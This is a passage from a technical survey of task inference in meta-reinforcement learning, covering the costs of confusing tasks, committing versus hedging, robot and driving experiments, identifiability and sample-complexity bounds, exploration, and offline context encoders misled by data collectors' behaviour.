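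If the bound ensures that no policy's predicted return is off by more than B, an agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted return loses at most 2B relative to the best policy. This is because the prediction may be up to B too high for the policy it picks and up to B too low for the best one. In the example with γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198, which is too large to guarantee anything.

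Nakhaei and colleagues' full bound has two more terms of the same form, one for information lost when the agent compresses its observations and one for flaws in the learned model. To compare the three sources of error, they trained extra networks that received the true task and measured how far apart the various predictions were. In most experiments on simulated robots, task inference was the largest source of error. The bound requires worst-case differences between predictions, but they measured ordinary distances, so the measurements can be used to rank the sources but not to calculate the lost return.

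### Which confusions matter

The bound treats all errors of the same size alike, whichever tasks the agent confuses. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, measure the cost of a particular confusion instead. Let πᶜ be the best policy for context c, and Gᶜ(π) the return of a policy π when c is the true context. The worst-case gap is

D(c) = max [Gᶜ(πᶜ) − Gᶜ(πᵏ)],

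where the maximum runs over all contexts k that the agent cannot tell apart from c, because they produce the same histories with the same probabilities under πᶜ. A context is critical if this gap is large.

In one example, a robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes all sizes. After a few actions, the robot can tell how strongly its motors respond, but it cannot determine the peg's size within a single trial. If it mistakes a small peg for a large one, it loses only a little time by going to the farther box, but if it mistakes a large peg for a small one, it goes to a box that the peg does not fit. No measure of the estimate's accuracy alone would show that the second mistake is worse.

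The gap is close to zero when balancing a pole on a moving cart, because the best action hardly depends on the pole's length. When the engines are swapped, the gap may be the difference between landing and crashing.

In experiments with a legged robot in *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), wrong parameters had little effect on one task but clearly worsened another. When the friction of the floor changed abruptly, a controller that re-estimated the friction had a much more accurate value than one with fixed parameters, but the two followed the commanded speed about equally well. In the other task, the robot had to push a box 0.5 m sideways. The box ended up 0.42 m from its target with fixed parameters, 0.28 m with re-estimated parameters, and 0.12 m with the true parameters. Re-estimation therefore removed only about half of the extra error caused by the fixed parameters.

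### When committing pays

An agent that is unsure of its task often has a third choice besides the policies for the two candidate tasks: a cautious policy that does tolerably well in both. Suppose that the lander has one policy for normal engines and one for swapped engines, and that each earns 100 in the right mode and −100 in the wrong one. A third policy leaves the side engines off and settles for a rough landing away from the pad, which earns 40 in either mode. These payoffs are invented. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, acting on it earns on average

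100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

which is more than 40 only if p is above 0.7.

In general, the threshold is (cautious − wrong) / (right − wrong), where each term is the payoff for that outcome. If a crash lost the agent 1,000 points instead of 100, the agent would need to be right more than 94.5% of the time for committing to have a higher average payoff than being cautious.

The payoff from committing to a guess depends on how often the guess is right, which may differ from the agent's belief. In the windy lander example, suppose the agent's model gives a test burst an 80% chance of turning the craft the normal way if the engines are normal and a 20% chance if they are swapped. The true chances are 60% and 40%. After one normal turn, the agent's belief in normal engines is 0.8, so it commits, expecting to earn 60. But its guess is right only 60% of the time, so it earns 20 on average. An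 agent with the correct figures has a belief of 0.6 after the same burst, so it flies cautiously and earns 40. Both agents have the same data and the same best guess, but the second earns twice as much because its belief reflects how unreliable the guess is.

Too much caution also reduces reward. With these payoffs, an agent that hedges when its guess was right earns 60 points less than it would have by committing, whereas an agent that commits to the wrong mode earns 140 points less than the cautious policy would have. Hedging becomes the larger mistake if the cautious policy earns little enough. If it earned −20, needless hedging would lose 120 points and a wrong commitment only 80.

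### How a mistake can persist

An agent's actions determine which data it gets, so more data may not correct a wrong belief. If an action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities in two contexts, the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal and the belief does not change. The cautious lander policy never fires a side engine, so an agent that chooses it because it is unsure about the engines will still be unsure when it lands. It may choose the same policy in the next episode for the same reason. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, whether the agent can identify a context depends on the policy it follows.

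Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLA-MPPI* that a robot cannot observe the mass of a stationary object that it is not touching. In a hypothetical example, a robot that can push up to 10 kg finds a 5 kg box in its way and wrongly estimates that the box weighs 15 kg. It makes a long detour every time it passes, and because it never touches the box, it never corrects the estimate. If it had instead mistaken a 15 kg box for a 5 kg one, it would have tried to push the box, failed once and corrected the estimate.

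Jung and colleagues' controller keeps its current estimate until another candidate fits the recent motion better by a set margin. This prevents noise from making it switch back and forth, but a wrong estimate also stays in place as long as the robot's movements provide no evidence against it.

In other cases, the agent gets informative data but misinterprets them, as Yu and colleagues' first estimator did when its own errors caused unfamiliar motion. Sometimes the agent gets the evidence only when the damage occurs. When the legged robot in *RMA* crossed an oily plastic sheet, its adaptation module's estimate changed after its feet had begun to slip, about two seconds into the run. The robot recovered and kept walking, and it succeeded in 90% of its runs over the oil.

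### Legged robots with and without adaptation

Some of the most direct evidence comes from legged robots, because researchers can switch off the adaptation or hold the estimate constant without changing the rest of the controller. Several teams have done this on real robots.

*RMA* (2021) tested three trained policies per method in simulation, each for 1,000 episodes. Friction, payload, motor strength and other conditions changed at random during an episode, about once every hundred steps.

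| Policy | Success rate | Average forward reward |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with the true summary of the conditions | 76.2% | 5.23 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 5.22 |
| Trained to cope without any estimate | 62.4% | 4.62 |
| Estimates the physical parameters directly | 56.5% | 4.82 |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% | 4.72 |

RMA came close to the oracle. Its policy without the module and the policy that tried to estimate every physical parameter both succeeded less often than a policy that had never had an estimate. That policy had learned to walk very conservatively, which explains why it succeeded more often than the other two but earned less forward reward. These results are consistent with the lander calculation, in which caution is worse than acting on a good estimate but better than acting on a bad one if the aim is to avoid failure.

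*RMA* tested each method on a real robot dog weighing about 12 kg, with five trials per task, or two when a method failed so badly that it might damage the robot. With the module, the robot carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate. Without it, the robot rarely fell with more than 8 kg on its back but did not move forward, a failure that a test counting only falls would have missed.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the estimate more cleanly. Its policy takes a description of the robot's body as an input, including the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk. One version always uses the description of an undamaged, unloaded robot, while in the other a separate network infers the description from the last 0.4 seconds of motion. Both versions use the same policy weights. Li and colleagues restricted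 the joints of the front right leg or put battery packs on the back of a real 15.7 kg robot dog, and ran ten trials per condition. A trial failed if the robot fell or a joint moved dangerously fast.

| Change to the robot | Success with the fixed, wrong description | Success with the inferred description |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg joints limited to 10% of their range | 0% | 30% |
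| Load of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% |
| Load of 5 kg | 0% | 50% |

With a 5 kg load, the robot lasted about 4 seconds on average using the wrong description and 10 seconds using the inferred one. Ten trials leave a wide margin of error for each figure, but the robot did better with the inferred description under all four conditions. Even with the inferred description, it still failed half the time with the heavier load and most of the time with the leg almost locked.

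Jung and colleagues' controller plans its movements with a physics simulator instead of using reinforcement learning. From up to 10,000 candidate simulators that differ in properties such as payload or friction, it chooses the one that best predicts the last ten or twenty steps. They tested it in simulation on four tasks, with 50 trials each. The controller succeeded in 97.5% of all trials, compared with 25.5% for a planner that kept its original simulator and 98.5% for an oracle. In the three tasks where falls counted, the planner that kept its original simulator fell in 65% of trials, and the other two never fell.

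The fixed planner's average combines very different results across the four tasks. It succeeded in at least 90% of trials on one task, which accounts for at least 45 of its 51 successes, so it succeeded in at most 6 of the 150 trials on the other three. Its outdated model did little harm to the success rate on that one task but caused almost every trial on the others to fail.

The speed of the update also mattered. Another method used the same number of simulators and the same prediction errors, but it passed on an average of the candidates, adjusted more slowly when conditions changed, and succeeded in 74% of trials. In all these tests, the true conditions lay within the range of the candidates, which favours any method that chooses among them.

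Jung and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real robot dog, but with too few runs to estimate success rates. When they added 2.3 kg to one side or disabled a leg, the robot fell with the fixed model and reached its goal with the adaptive one. It delivered a box that became heavier on the way with both models, but took 166 seconds with the fixed model and 74 with the adaptive one.

A better estimate may not be enough if the robot's policy has never learned to handle the conditions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a real robot that failed all five trials with an added 15 kg and all five on oily ground, even though its policy had been trained on randomly varied dynamics. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of data for each condition, adapted a learned model to the conditions and trained the policy further in that model. The robot then succeeded in four of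 five trials with the load and all five on the oil. This improvement came from retraining, so it does not show how much the robot could have gained from inferring its task while walking.

### Misjudged drivers

For a self-driving car, the hidden context can be another driver's character. The evidence here comes from traffic simulations, not from cars on the road.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (2020) describes a simulated car that has to turn right into dense traffic. Half of the other drivers are conservative and give way, while the rest are aggressive and ignore the car. The only advance clue is how far each driver closes the gap to the vehicle in front. Conservative drivers reduce it to between 50% and 80% of its original size, and aggressive drivers to between 40% and 70%. Every value within each range is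 equally likely, so a gap between 50% and 70% is no evidence of the driver's type. If a driver chose one gap and the car could measure it exactly, the car would learn the driver's type in a third of cases. Otherwise, its belief would stay at one half.

The researchers trained one network to infer the drivers' types and another to drive. With the same type of driving network but an inference network about 40% more accurate, the share of successful turns rose from about 20% to 30%. In most of the remaining failures, the car waited because the traffic left no safe gap, rather than crashing. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how many crashes better inference prevented.

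Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, counted collisions in simulations where two automated cars approach an intersection and each infers how aggressive the other is from its movements. The cars use a planner based on game theory instead of a learned policy. In the simplest version, each car assumes that the other already knows its aggressiveness. This false assumption biases the inference. For example, if car B speeds up because it wrongly predicts that car A will yield, A treats this as evidence that B is aggressive, not that B made a mistake. A then acts on its wrong estimate of B, and B uses A's reaction to estimate how aggressive A is.

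In 300 runs with randomly drawn levels of aggressiveness, cars that knew each other's level never collided. Cars with the biased inference collided in 12 of the 300 runs. The number fell to 4 when each car took into account that the other was still learning. It fell to zero when the cars also moved in ways that made their intentions clear, if they gave this goal enough weight. Collisions were rare even with the biased inference, so these comparisons rest on small counts.

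Soltanian and Zhang also constructed a lane merge in which the bias led to a collision. Each car initially assumed the other was as cautious as possible, but one was highly aggressive and the other moderately aggressive. With full information, or with the corrected inference, one car yielded and the merge was safe. The researchers chose the starting conditions to produce this result and note that biased inference does not always cause a crash.

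How a planner uses its uncertainty also affects its performance. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) compares planners that have to make several lane changes on a freeway among drivers whose dispositions are unknown. A planner that accounted for its uncertainty outperformed both an overconfident planner and a conservative one. The trade-off is the same as in the lander example, but here the planner has a better option because it can adjust its behaviour as it learns about the drivers.

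Many driving networks have no separate estimate of other drivers that a researcher could replace. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead describes interventions on such networks' internal predictions of where surrounding vehicles will go. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers counted 32 of 53 interventions as successful. Their results suggest that these predictions, and therefore errors in them, can influence the car's own plan.

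### When disease models disagree

In medicine, several models of the same disease may fit the data but lead to different treatment recommendations. A multi-model MDP, much like a latent MDP, combines a set of these models with a weight for each, and the goal is to find the treatment policy with the best weighted average outcome.

In a hypothetical example, one model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years at 20%, and another estimates it at 6%. A drug would lower the risk by a quarter, which is 5 percentage points in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Its side effects are about as bad for the patient as 3 points of extra risk. Treatment has a net benefit of 2 points if the first model is right and a net harm of 1.5 points if the second is.

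If the first model has a weight of 45% and the second 55%, a doctor who follows the more likely model will not prescribe the drug, even though its weighted average benefit is slightly positive (0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.075). A decision based on the weighted average changes when the first model's weight is about 43%, so a small error in the weights could reverse it. That error would do little harm on average, because the two options are almost equally good near that weight. An error that moved the correct model's weight from 90% to 10% would do more harm.

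The patient's own history will probably be only weak evidence about which model is right. A patient on the drug has an 85% chance of going ten years without a heart attack under the first model and a 95.5% chance under the second, so that outcome would lower the belief in the first model only from 45% to 42%. The treatment also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a patient who stayed healthy may have benefited from the drug or may have been at low risk from the start.

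A hidden-parameter MDP fits better when a doctor doesn't know how strongly a patient responds to a drug but can see the response within weeks in a measurement such as blood pressure. The doctor can then start with a low dose and raise it in steps, using each step to test the estimate of the patient's response. If the doctor instead assumes a weak response and starts with a high dose, the patient's blood pressure may fall too far before the first measurement reveals the mistake.

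## When there is too little data to tell tasks apart

An agent may have an accurate model of every possible task but too little data from the current episode to tell which task it is in. Or it may lack these models because it was trained on unlabelled episodes from a mixture of tasks. Longer episodes help an agent identify a task it already has a model of. To learn the models themselves, it also needs many episodes, sometimes more than it could collect.

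### Contexts that produce the same history

Some contexts are impossible to distinguish however long the agent watches. Xie and colleagues call a context c non-identifiable under a policy π if there is another context k for which

P(history | c, π) = P(history | k, π)

for every possible history. In the peg-insertion task, the strength of the arm's motors shows in every movement, but the size of the peg is non-identifiable until the peg meets a box. By then, the robot has already made the choice for which it needed the information. Xie and colleagues therefore train a policy to act cautiously about whatever it cannot identify.

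They suggest using the entropy of the belief as a rough measure of how identifiable a context is. Entropy is high when the belief is spread over many contexts. This works only if the belief is sound, and PEARL's belief, for example, can narrow even when the transitions carry no information.

An episode can also be too short to identify the context, even if the context is identifiable in principle. In *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) consider a website that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves, with far more items to choose from. The visitor's type may never become clear. The website can still learn which item to recommend after a given sequence of clicks, and the best such policy does not require identifying the type by the end of the visit.

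### How many steps identification takes

How quickly an agent can identify a task depends on how much the tasks differ. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, call a latent MDP δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, the next-state probabilities of any two tasks differ by at least δ in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). If a test burst turns the lander the normal way 80% of the time in one task and 20% in the other, the distance for that burst is 0.6. With 60% and 40%, it is 0.2.

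With M tasks and an acceptable error of ε, the number of steps needed is of the order of

log(M/ε) / δ².

For 10 tasks and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, this is about 690 steps at δ = 0.1 and 28 at δ = 0.5. The number of tasks matters much less than their separation. Doubling the number of tasks to 20 adds only about 70 steps at δ = 0.1, whereas halving δ quadruples the total.

To see where the square comes from, suppose an event has a probability of 55% in task A and 45% in task B, so δ = 0.1. Each time the event happens, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22, and each time it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. A single observation therefore provides little evidence, roughly in proportion to δ. Most observations also cancel out. If A is the true task, 100 observations contain on average 55 that favour A and 45 that favour B, a surplus of 10, which is also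 proportional to δ. The average evidence gained per step is the evidence from one observation multiplied by the surplus per observation, so it is roughly proportional to δ².

Chance can easily hide such a small surplus. The majority favours the wrong task in about one run in seven after 100 observations, and in about one in 50 after 400.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with M known tasks, the most likely task after n transitions is wrong with probability at most M · exp(−δ²n/2). For 10 tasks, guaranteeing an error probability of at most 0.01 with this bound takes 1,382 transitions at δ = 0.1 or 56 at δ = 0.5, twice as many as the simple formula gives.

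Strong separation is demanding because it requires every action in every state to provide evidence about the task. The lander with swapped engines does not meet this condition, since firing the main engine has the same effect in both tasks.

Even with strong separation and perfect models, finding a good policy takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues' planning algorithm prepares a response to every history until it can identify the task, then follows the best policy for the most likely task. For 10 tasks with 10 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.5 and an error of 0.01, their bound on its running time exceeds 10⁸⁸ operations. They also show that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general.

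### Learning tasks that nobody has labelled

An agent that has to learn the tasks from unlabelled episodes faces a harder problem. Kwon and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that, in the worst case, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as

(SA/M)ᴹ / ε²,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the acceptable loss of reward. The number of tasks is in the exponent.

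The proof uses a kind of combination lock. In an example with five tasks, ten actions and episodes of five steps, a secret sequence of five actions earns a reward only in task 1. In that task, a wrong action at any of the first four steps leads to a dead end. Each of the other four tasks has one step at which the right action leads to the dead end and all the others avoid it. All actions are safe before that step, and after it the task behaves like task 1, except that it never gives a reward.

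As a result, a fifth of all episodes reach the dead end at each of the first four steps, whatever the agent does. Without labels, the agent can't tell from a dead end whether its action was right. It can only try all 100,000 complete sequences, each of them several times, because even the right one earns a reward only when task 1 comes up.

If someone revealed the task label after each episode, the agent could use the episodes from task 1 to find the secret sequence one action at a time. That would take at most 50 episodes of task 1, or roughly 250 episodes in all. Kwon and colleagues prove that, in general, such labels let an agent learn in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially. An agent that already knew the five tasks would play the secret sequence at once, without identifying the task.

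Separation between the tasks helps only if episodes are long enough. Chen and colleagues take a hard example of this sort, make many copies of each task, and give each copy an added signal with slightly different probabilities. Any two copies then differ by at least δ at every step, but the copies of one task, taken together, produce almost the same sequences of signals as the copies of another. If episodes are shorter than the order of log(M/ε)/δ² steps, no algorithm can learn a good policy in every such case from a polynomial number of episodes. Their algorithm can do so when episodes are slightly longer than this threshold.

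Learning tasks may require longer episodes than identifying them. Suppose N steps are always enough to identify a known task with certainty. Chen and colleagues show that learning such tasks without labels is feasible if episodes last at least 2N steps. If episodes are n steps shorter than 2N, the number needed can grow as Aⁿ⁻¹, where A is the number of actions. With ten actions and n = 6, Aⁿ⁻¹ is 100,000.

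*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the best guarantee that doesn't assume any separation between tasks. For a small, fixed number of tasks, the number of episodes its algorithm needs is a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, raised to the power of the number of tasks. This roughly matches the 2021 lower bound, and it makes learning manageable in theory for two or three tasks but not for twenty. Earlier general methods needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with episode length. Bandits are easier because they have only one state, so the agent doesn't need a sequence of actions to reach the reward. The 2022 paper on latent bandits shows that the number of episodes they need grows only polynomially with the number of actions, provided there are few tasks or the episodes are short.

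Small simulations in the 2021 paper show that learning without labels can fail. On random problems with 7 tasks, 15 states and 3 actions, the algorithm found the optimal policy when it received the task label after each episode. When it had to infer the labels starting from a poor model of the tasks, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy. With a good initial model, it did as well as with the true labels. Kwon and colleagues also tested a method for finding a good initial model from scratch. Even with 3 tasks, 7 states and 2 actions, the method used a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones, and it failed when the tasks were too similar.

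### Identify first, then commit

Suppose now that the agent knows all M tasks and faces one of them for many episodes. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study the agent's regret, the total reward it loses over all episodes compared with an agent that knows which task it faces. They need a much weaker separation: any two tasks must have at least one state and action whose next-state probabilities differ by at least λ (measured as the sum of the absolute differences). The lander meets this condition because firing a side engine reveals the mode.

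The basic method, which they adapt from earlier work, is called identify-then-commit:

1. Pick two of the remaining candidate tasks at random.
2. Find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
3. Go to that state repeatedly, take the action and record what happens.
4. Eliminate the candidate that makes these records less likely.
5. Repeat until one candidate is left, then follow its optimal policy in all remaining episodes.

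The third step is hard because the best route to the informative state may depend on the task, which the agent does not know. The agent therefore tries the best route for each remaining candidate in turn. With M − 1 eliminations and up to M routes for each, the number of routes it may have to try grows with M². For H episodes of T steps, the regret is at most on the order of T · M² · log(MH)/λ⁴, ignoring some logarithmic factors. The method is attractive because this bound grows slowly with H. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 only doubles log H, whereas without separation regret can grow with the square root of H, so the same increase may multiply it by ten.

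Mutti and Tamar also prove that, under this kind of separation alone, regret must grow at least linearly with M in the worst case. Their example has a different optimal action for each task, but that action is only slightly better than the alternatives. An agent that sticks to nearly optimal actions therefore learns very little about its task. Other actions are clearly worse but reveal the task much faster, so the agent does better by taking those first.

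Additional structure among the tasks can reduce the number of tests. A film website could first find out which genre a visitor likes and then test individual films within that genre. The tasks then form K clusters of at most N tasks each. In other cases, a single test splits the candidate tasks into two large groups, and the agent narrows them down by following a tree of such tests. A few revealing policies may also collect all the necessary evidence, whatever the task is. In Mutti and Tamar's example, an agent exploring unknown terrain in the dark can light a torch before choosing a direction.

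| Structure of 120 tasks | Factor in the regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair differs somewhere | M² | 14,400 |
| 10 clusters of 12 tasks | K² + N² | 244 |
| Each test removes about half of the candidates | log₂ M | about 7 |
| 5 revealing policies | number of policies | 5 |

The examples are invented, and the factors leave out everything else in the bounds, so they do not predict regret. But they show that how tasks differ can matter more than the number of tasks.

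In *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits*, Mutti, Kwon and colleagues (2025) turn the tree into a practical method for bandits. They compute a decision tree in advance that specifies which arm to test next, and a doctor, for instance, could read it like a diagnostic flowchart. In simulation, the method needed fewer than 1,000 pulls on average to identify which of 40 bandits, each with 40 arms, it was playing.

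They also tested it on five bandits in which the informative arms were never the best ones. An optimistic algorithm, which favours the arm with the highest plausible payoff, kept pulling nearly optimal arms that revealed little, and its regret grew steadily. The decision tree identified the task sooner than posterior sampling did but had higher regret, because its tests gave up more reward. Identifying the task as fast as possible therefore doesn't always earn the most reward.

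### From finite lists to neural networks

These theorems concern finite lists of tasks, and most also assume a finite number of states. Mutti and Tamar's analysis of identify-then-commit assumes that the algorithm starts with perfect models of every task. None of these assumptions holds for a deep network that controls a robot. Friction, for example, varies continuously, so some values are always too close to tell apart in one episode. For such an agent, separation probably matters only between tasks that require different behaviour.

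No encoder, however large, can distinguish contexts that produce the same histories under the policy in use. If an encoder assigns high probability to one task after a few steps although the tasks hardly differ, that confidence must come from its prior or from a flaw in its training. The legged robots could infer damage or a load from 0.4 seconds of motion because these changes affect the motion strongly.

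The guarantees are for algorithms that compare exact likelihoods, so they don't automatically apply to a learned encoder, whose approximation may ignore some evidence or count it twice. The formulas are also too loose for estimating how many steps a robot needs. At λ = 0.1, the factor 1/λ⁴ alone is 10,000.

The exponential lower bound is also a worst case, and many deep learning methods avoid its main difficulty because they train in a simulator that supplies the task labels. Even PEARL, which gets no description of the task, trains on histories that are already grouped by task. The bound is more relevant to an agent that learns from real users or patients, where each short episode may come from a different, unlabelled task.

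### Exploring to find out the task

Because the data depend on the agent's actions, the agent can often choose to collect more informative data, but it gives up the reward it could have earned in the meantime. Suppose an agent needs 28 steps to identify its task, earns nothing during those steps, and then earns 1 per step. A cautious policy would earn 0.5 per step from the start. In an episode of 30 steps, identifying the task earns 2 in total and the cautious policy earns 15. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the totals are 972 and 500. The totals are equal when the episode lasts 56 steps.

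Probing may also be dangerous. A robot may only be able to find out whether ice will carry its weight by stepping on it. Identify-then-commit repeats its tests many times, which is acceptable only if the agent can survive them or start again. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) points out that whether a physical state is safe can depend on the agent's belief. Suppose a tilted lander can recover only by firing the correct side burst. It has a 99% chance of recovering if it is rightly 99% sure of its engine mode, but only an even chance if it has no idea. It is safer to test the engine before getting into that position.

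A Bayes-adaptive agent can work out whether a test is worth doing, whereas posterior sampling never tests only to gain information. Suppose the exit from a cave is in one of 16 tunnels, and lighting a torch shows the exit but takes as long as trying one tunnel. Posterior sampling never lights the torch and tries 8.5 tunnels on average. The Bayes-adaptive agent lights the torch, but would try tunnels instead if the torch took so long to light that this was quicker.

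Posterior sampling remains popular because it is much easier to compute. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) improves it by learning the prior from earlier tasks. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent built around posterior sampling that kept the original algorithm's efficient exploration in experiments. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes other methods that train one network to explore and another to use what the first finds.

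*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trains transformers only to identify a hidden fact about the task, such as which arm of a bandit is best. One network learns to estimate the probability of each possible answer from the history. A second network chooses the next test or decides to stop. In one version, this second network loses 1 point for every test and, when it stops, receives λ times the probability of the most likely answer. Here λ sets how much accuracy counts relative to the number of tests.

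The windy lander shows why the second network has to plan ahead. After one test burst, the agent is 80% sure of its engine mode. One more burst would either confirm the first result or cancel it, and the agent's expected confidence would stay at exactly 80%. Two more bursts would raise the expected confidence to 89.6%. With λ = 50, that increase is worth 4.8 points, and the two bursts subtract only 2. An agent that looked only one burst ahead would expect no gain and stop too early.

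On bandits and search problems, the transformers performed about as well as established adaptive methods, without being given a model of how tests relate to answers. However, training requires the true answer for each task. The reward also depends on the number of tests but not on their cost or the damage they might do, so the method suits diagnosis better than control. Uninformative rewards are a further obstacle in ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to guide exploration by learning task similarity from dynamics rather than rewards.

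Two papers from 2026 find that agents based on language models explore too little. *Clearing the Fog* found that only 0.10% of the actions in the expert demonstrations used to train such agents were exploratory. The demonstrations leave out the steps an expert would need to find the solution. On a simulated shopping site, an agent trained on them almost never opened the next page of results or went back. Further training by reinforcement learning improved its choice among the items on the page but did not restore exploration, since an agent that hardly ever explores during training has almost no chance to learn that exploring helps.

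*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave language-model agents a separate stage to explore the environment before they began a task. Agents trained only on task reward usually gained little from this stage, and some did worse with it. Agents rewarded only for how much of the environment they covered succeeded at more tasks than the original model.

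## Encoders that mistake the data collector's behaviour for the task

Exploring does not help an agent whose context encoder misinterprets the data it collects. Encoders trained on fixed datasets are prone to mistaking the data collector's behaviour for the task. In offline meta-reinforcement learning, the agent never interacts with the training tasks. Researchers usually train a separate ordinary agent on each task and use its recorded interactions as the dataset, so the data for each task comes from a policy that was learning to solve it. An encoder can often identify the task from the recorded states and actions alone, ignoring the rewards and the dynamics. After deployment, the agent collects its own history without knowing the task, so the states and actions in that history mislead the encoder.

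### Two goals and two collectors

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. The goal is at the left end in one task and at the right end in the other. Each task has a data collector that walks to its own goal on 95% of its trips and to the other end on 5%. A robot that reaches the goal receives a reward only half the time, and a robot that reaches the wrong end never receives one.

A new agent with no idea where the goal is walks to the right and gets no reward. This outcome has a probability of 0.5 if the goal is on the right and 1 if it is on the left, so the agent's belief in "right" should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. But in the training data, unrewarded trips to the right come mostly from the task whose goal is on the right. They make up 47.5% (0.95 × 0.5) of the trips in that task and only 5% in the other. An encoder that fits the training data perfectly therefore gives "right" a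 probability of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05) = 90%.

The agent then walks to the right again. Each unrewarded trip should halve the odds of "right", but the encoder multiplies them by 9.5 if the collectors chose a direction independently for each trip. After two such trips, the agent's probability for "right" is 99% when it should be 20%.

The encoder's output is the correct Bayesian belief for the training data, where the direction of travel is evidence about the task. Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025) argue in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* that most offline in-context methods have this weakness because they approximate Bayesian inference for the training distribution. Lee and colleagues' guarantee for DPT excludes the problem by assuming that the data collector chose actions without knowing the task.

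If the collectors always walked to their own goals, the direction would identify the task perfectly, and training would not push the encoder to use the rewards. Li, Vuong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, found a similar failure in simulated tasks that differed in the direction a robot should run. They first trained a separate policy on each task's dataset, which worked well, and then trained a single policy with a task encoder to imitate them all. The imitation error became small, but the combined policy did badly even on the training tasks and often made the robot run the wrong way. It started each test with random actions, and Li and colleagues argue that the encoder inferred whichever task had data that happened to resemble those actions.

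### When the data cannot teach the difference

A better encoder is not always enough to identify the task. Suppose that the collectors always walk to their own goals and that the reward signal always works. One dataset shows rewards at the left end and the other shows rewards at the right end. These records could come from two tasks with one goal each, or from a single task with rewards at both ends and two robots with different habits. No record shows a robot reaching the right end and finding no reward, so even unlimited data of this kind would not show which explanation is correct.

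Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) call this problem MDP ambiguity in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*. Data are ambiguous if a single MDP, combined with two different policies, could have produced the datasets of two tasks. There is no ambiguity if every pair of tasks has at least one state and action that both tasks' data collectors sometimes visit and where the rewards or next-state probabilities differ. Unlike in the non-identifiable contexts of the previous section, the deployed agent's history may contain enough information to identify the task, but the encoder could not learn from the training data how to use it.

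Dorfman and colleagues propose policy replaying as a remedy. For each task, the engineers pick one of the collectors at random, run it for an episode and repeat. Every dataset then comes from the same mixture of policies. In the corridor, half the trips in each task go each way, so the encoder can't infer the task from the direction, and the records now include trips that end without a reward. Replaying is guaranteed to make the data identifiable if each original collector, in its own task, sometimes visited a state and action that distinguishes its task from each of the others.

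Replaying normally requires collecting new data. Existing recordings are enough only if the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known. The engineers can then take a recorded trip to the right and replace its rewards with those the left-goal task would have given, which produces exactly what the collector would have experienced there. If the tasks differ in their dynamics, the robot would have reached different states, which the old record does not contain. Likewise, a hospital could rescore a recorded treatment by a new criterion but could not work out from the record how a different patient would have responded.

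Dorfman and colleagues tested reward relabelling on simulated tasks, including one in which a point robot had to find a hidden goal on a semicircle. With relabelled data, the agent searched along the semicircle in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, even though each agent that collected the data had learned only to go to its own goal. Without relabelling, the agent inferred that the goal was at the first point it visited on the semicircle. Relabelling made little difference for a simulated cheetah that had to run at an unknown speed, because rewards at every step already distinguish the tasks.

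The collectors' starting positions also mattered. In a version of the semicircle task with a four-legged robot, the agent's average return was 171.8 when the collectors started from points across a large region and 99.2 when they always started from the same point. A stronger offline learning algorithm raised these figures only to 176.0 and 112.4.

### Making the encoder compare rewards

When the true reward functions are unknown, relabelling can use learned ones. Li and colleagues train a reward model for each task. They then take a history hⱼ from task j and make a copy h̃ in which the model for task i has replaced the rewards. With hᵢ as a real history from task i, the encoder minimises the triplet loss

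max(0, d(h̃, hᵢ) − d(h̃, hⱼ) + m),

averaged over all other tasks j. Here d is the distance between the encoder's outputs for two histories, and m is a margin. The loss pulls the relabelled history towards task i and away from task j. Since h̃ and hⱼ contain the same states and actions, the encoder can separate them only by their rewards. The weak point is the reward model, which has to predict rewards in places that the collector for task i may never have visited.

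FOCAL, a method from 2021 that later papers use as a baseline, does not relabel anything. For two histories with encodings z₁ and z₂, its loss is

‖z₁ − z₂‖² if they come from the same task, and
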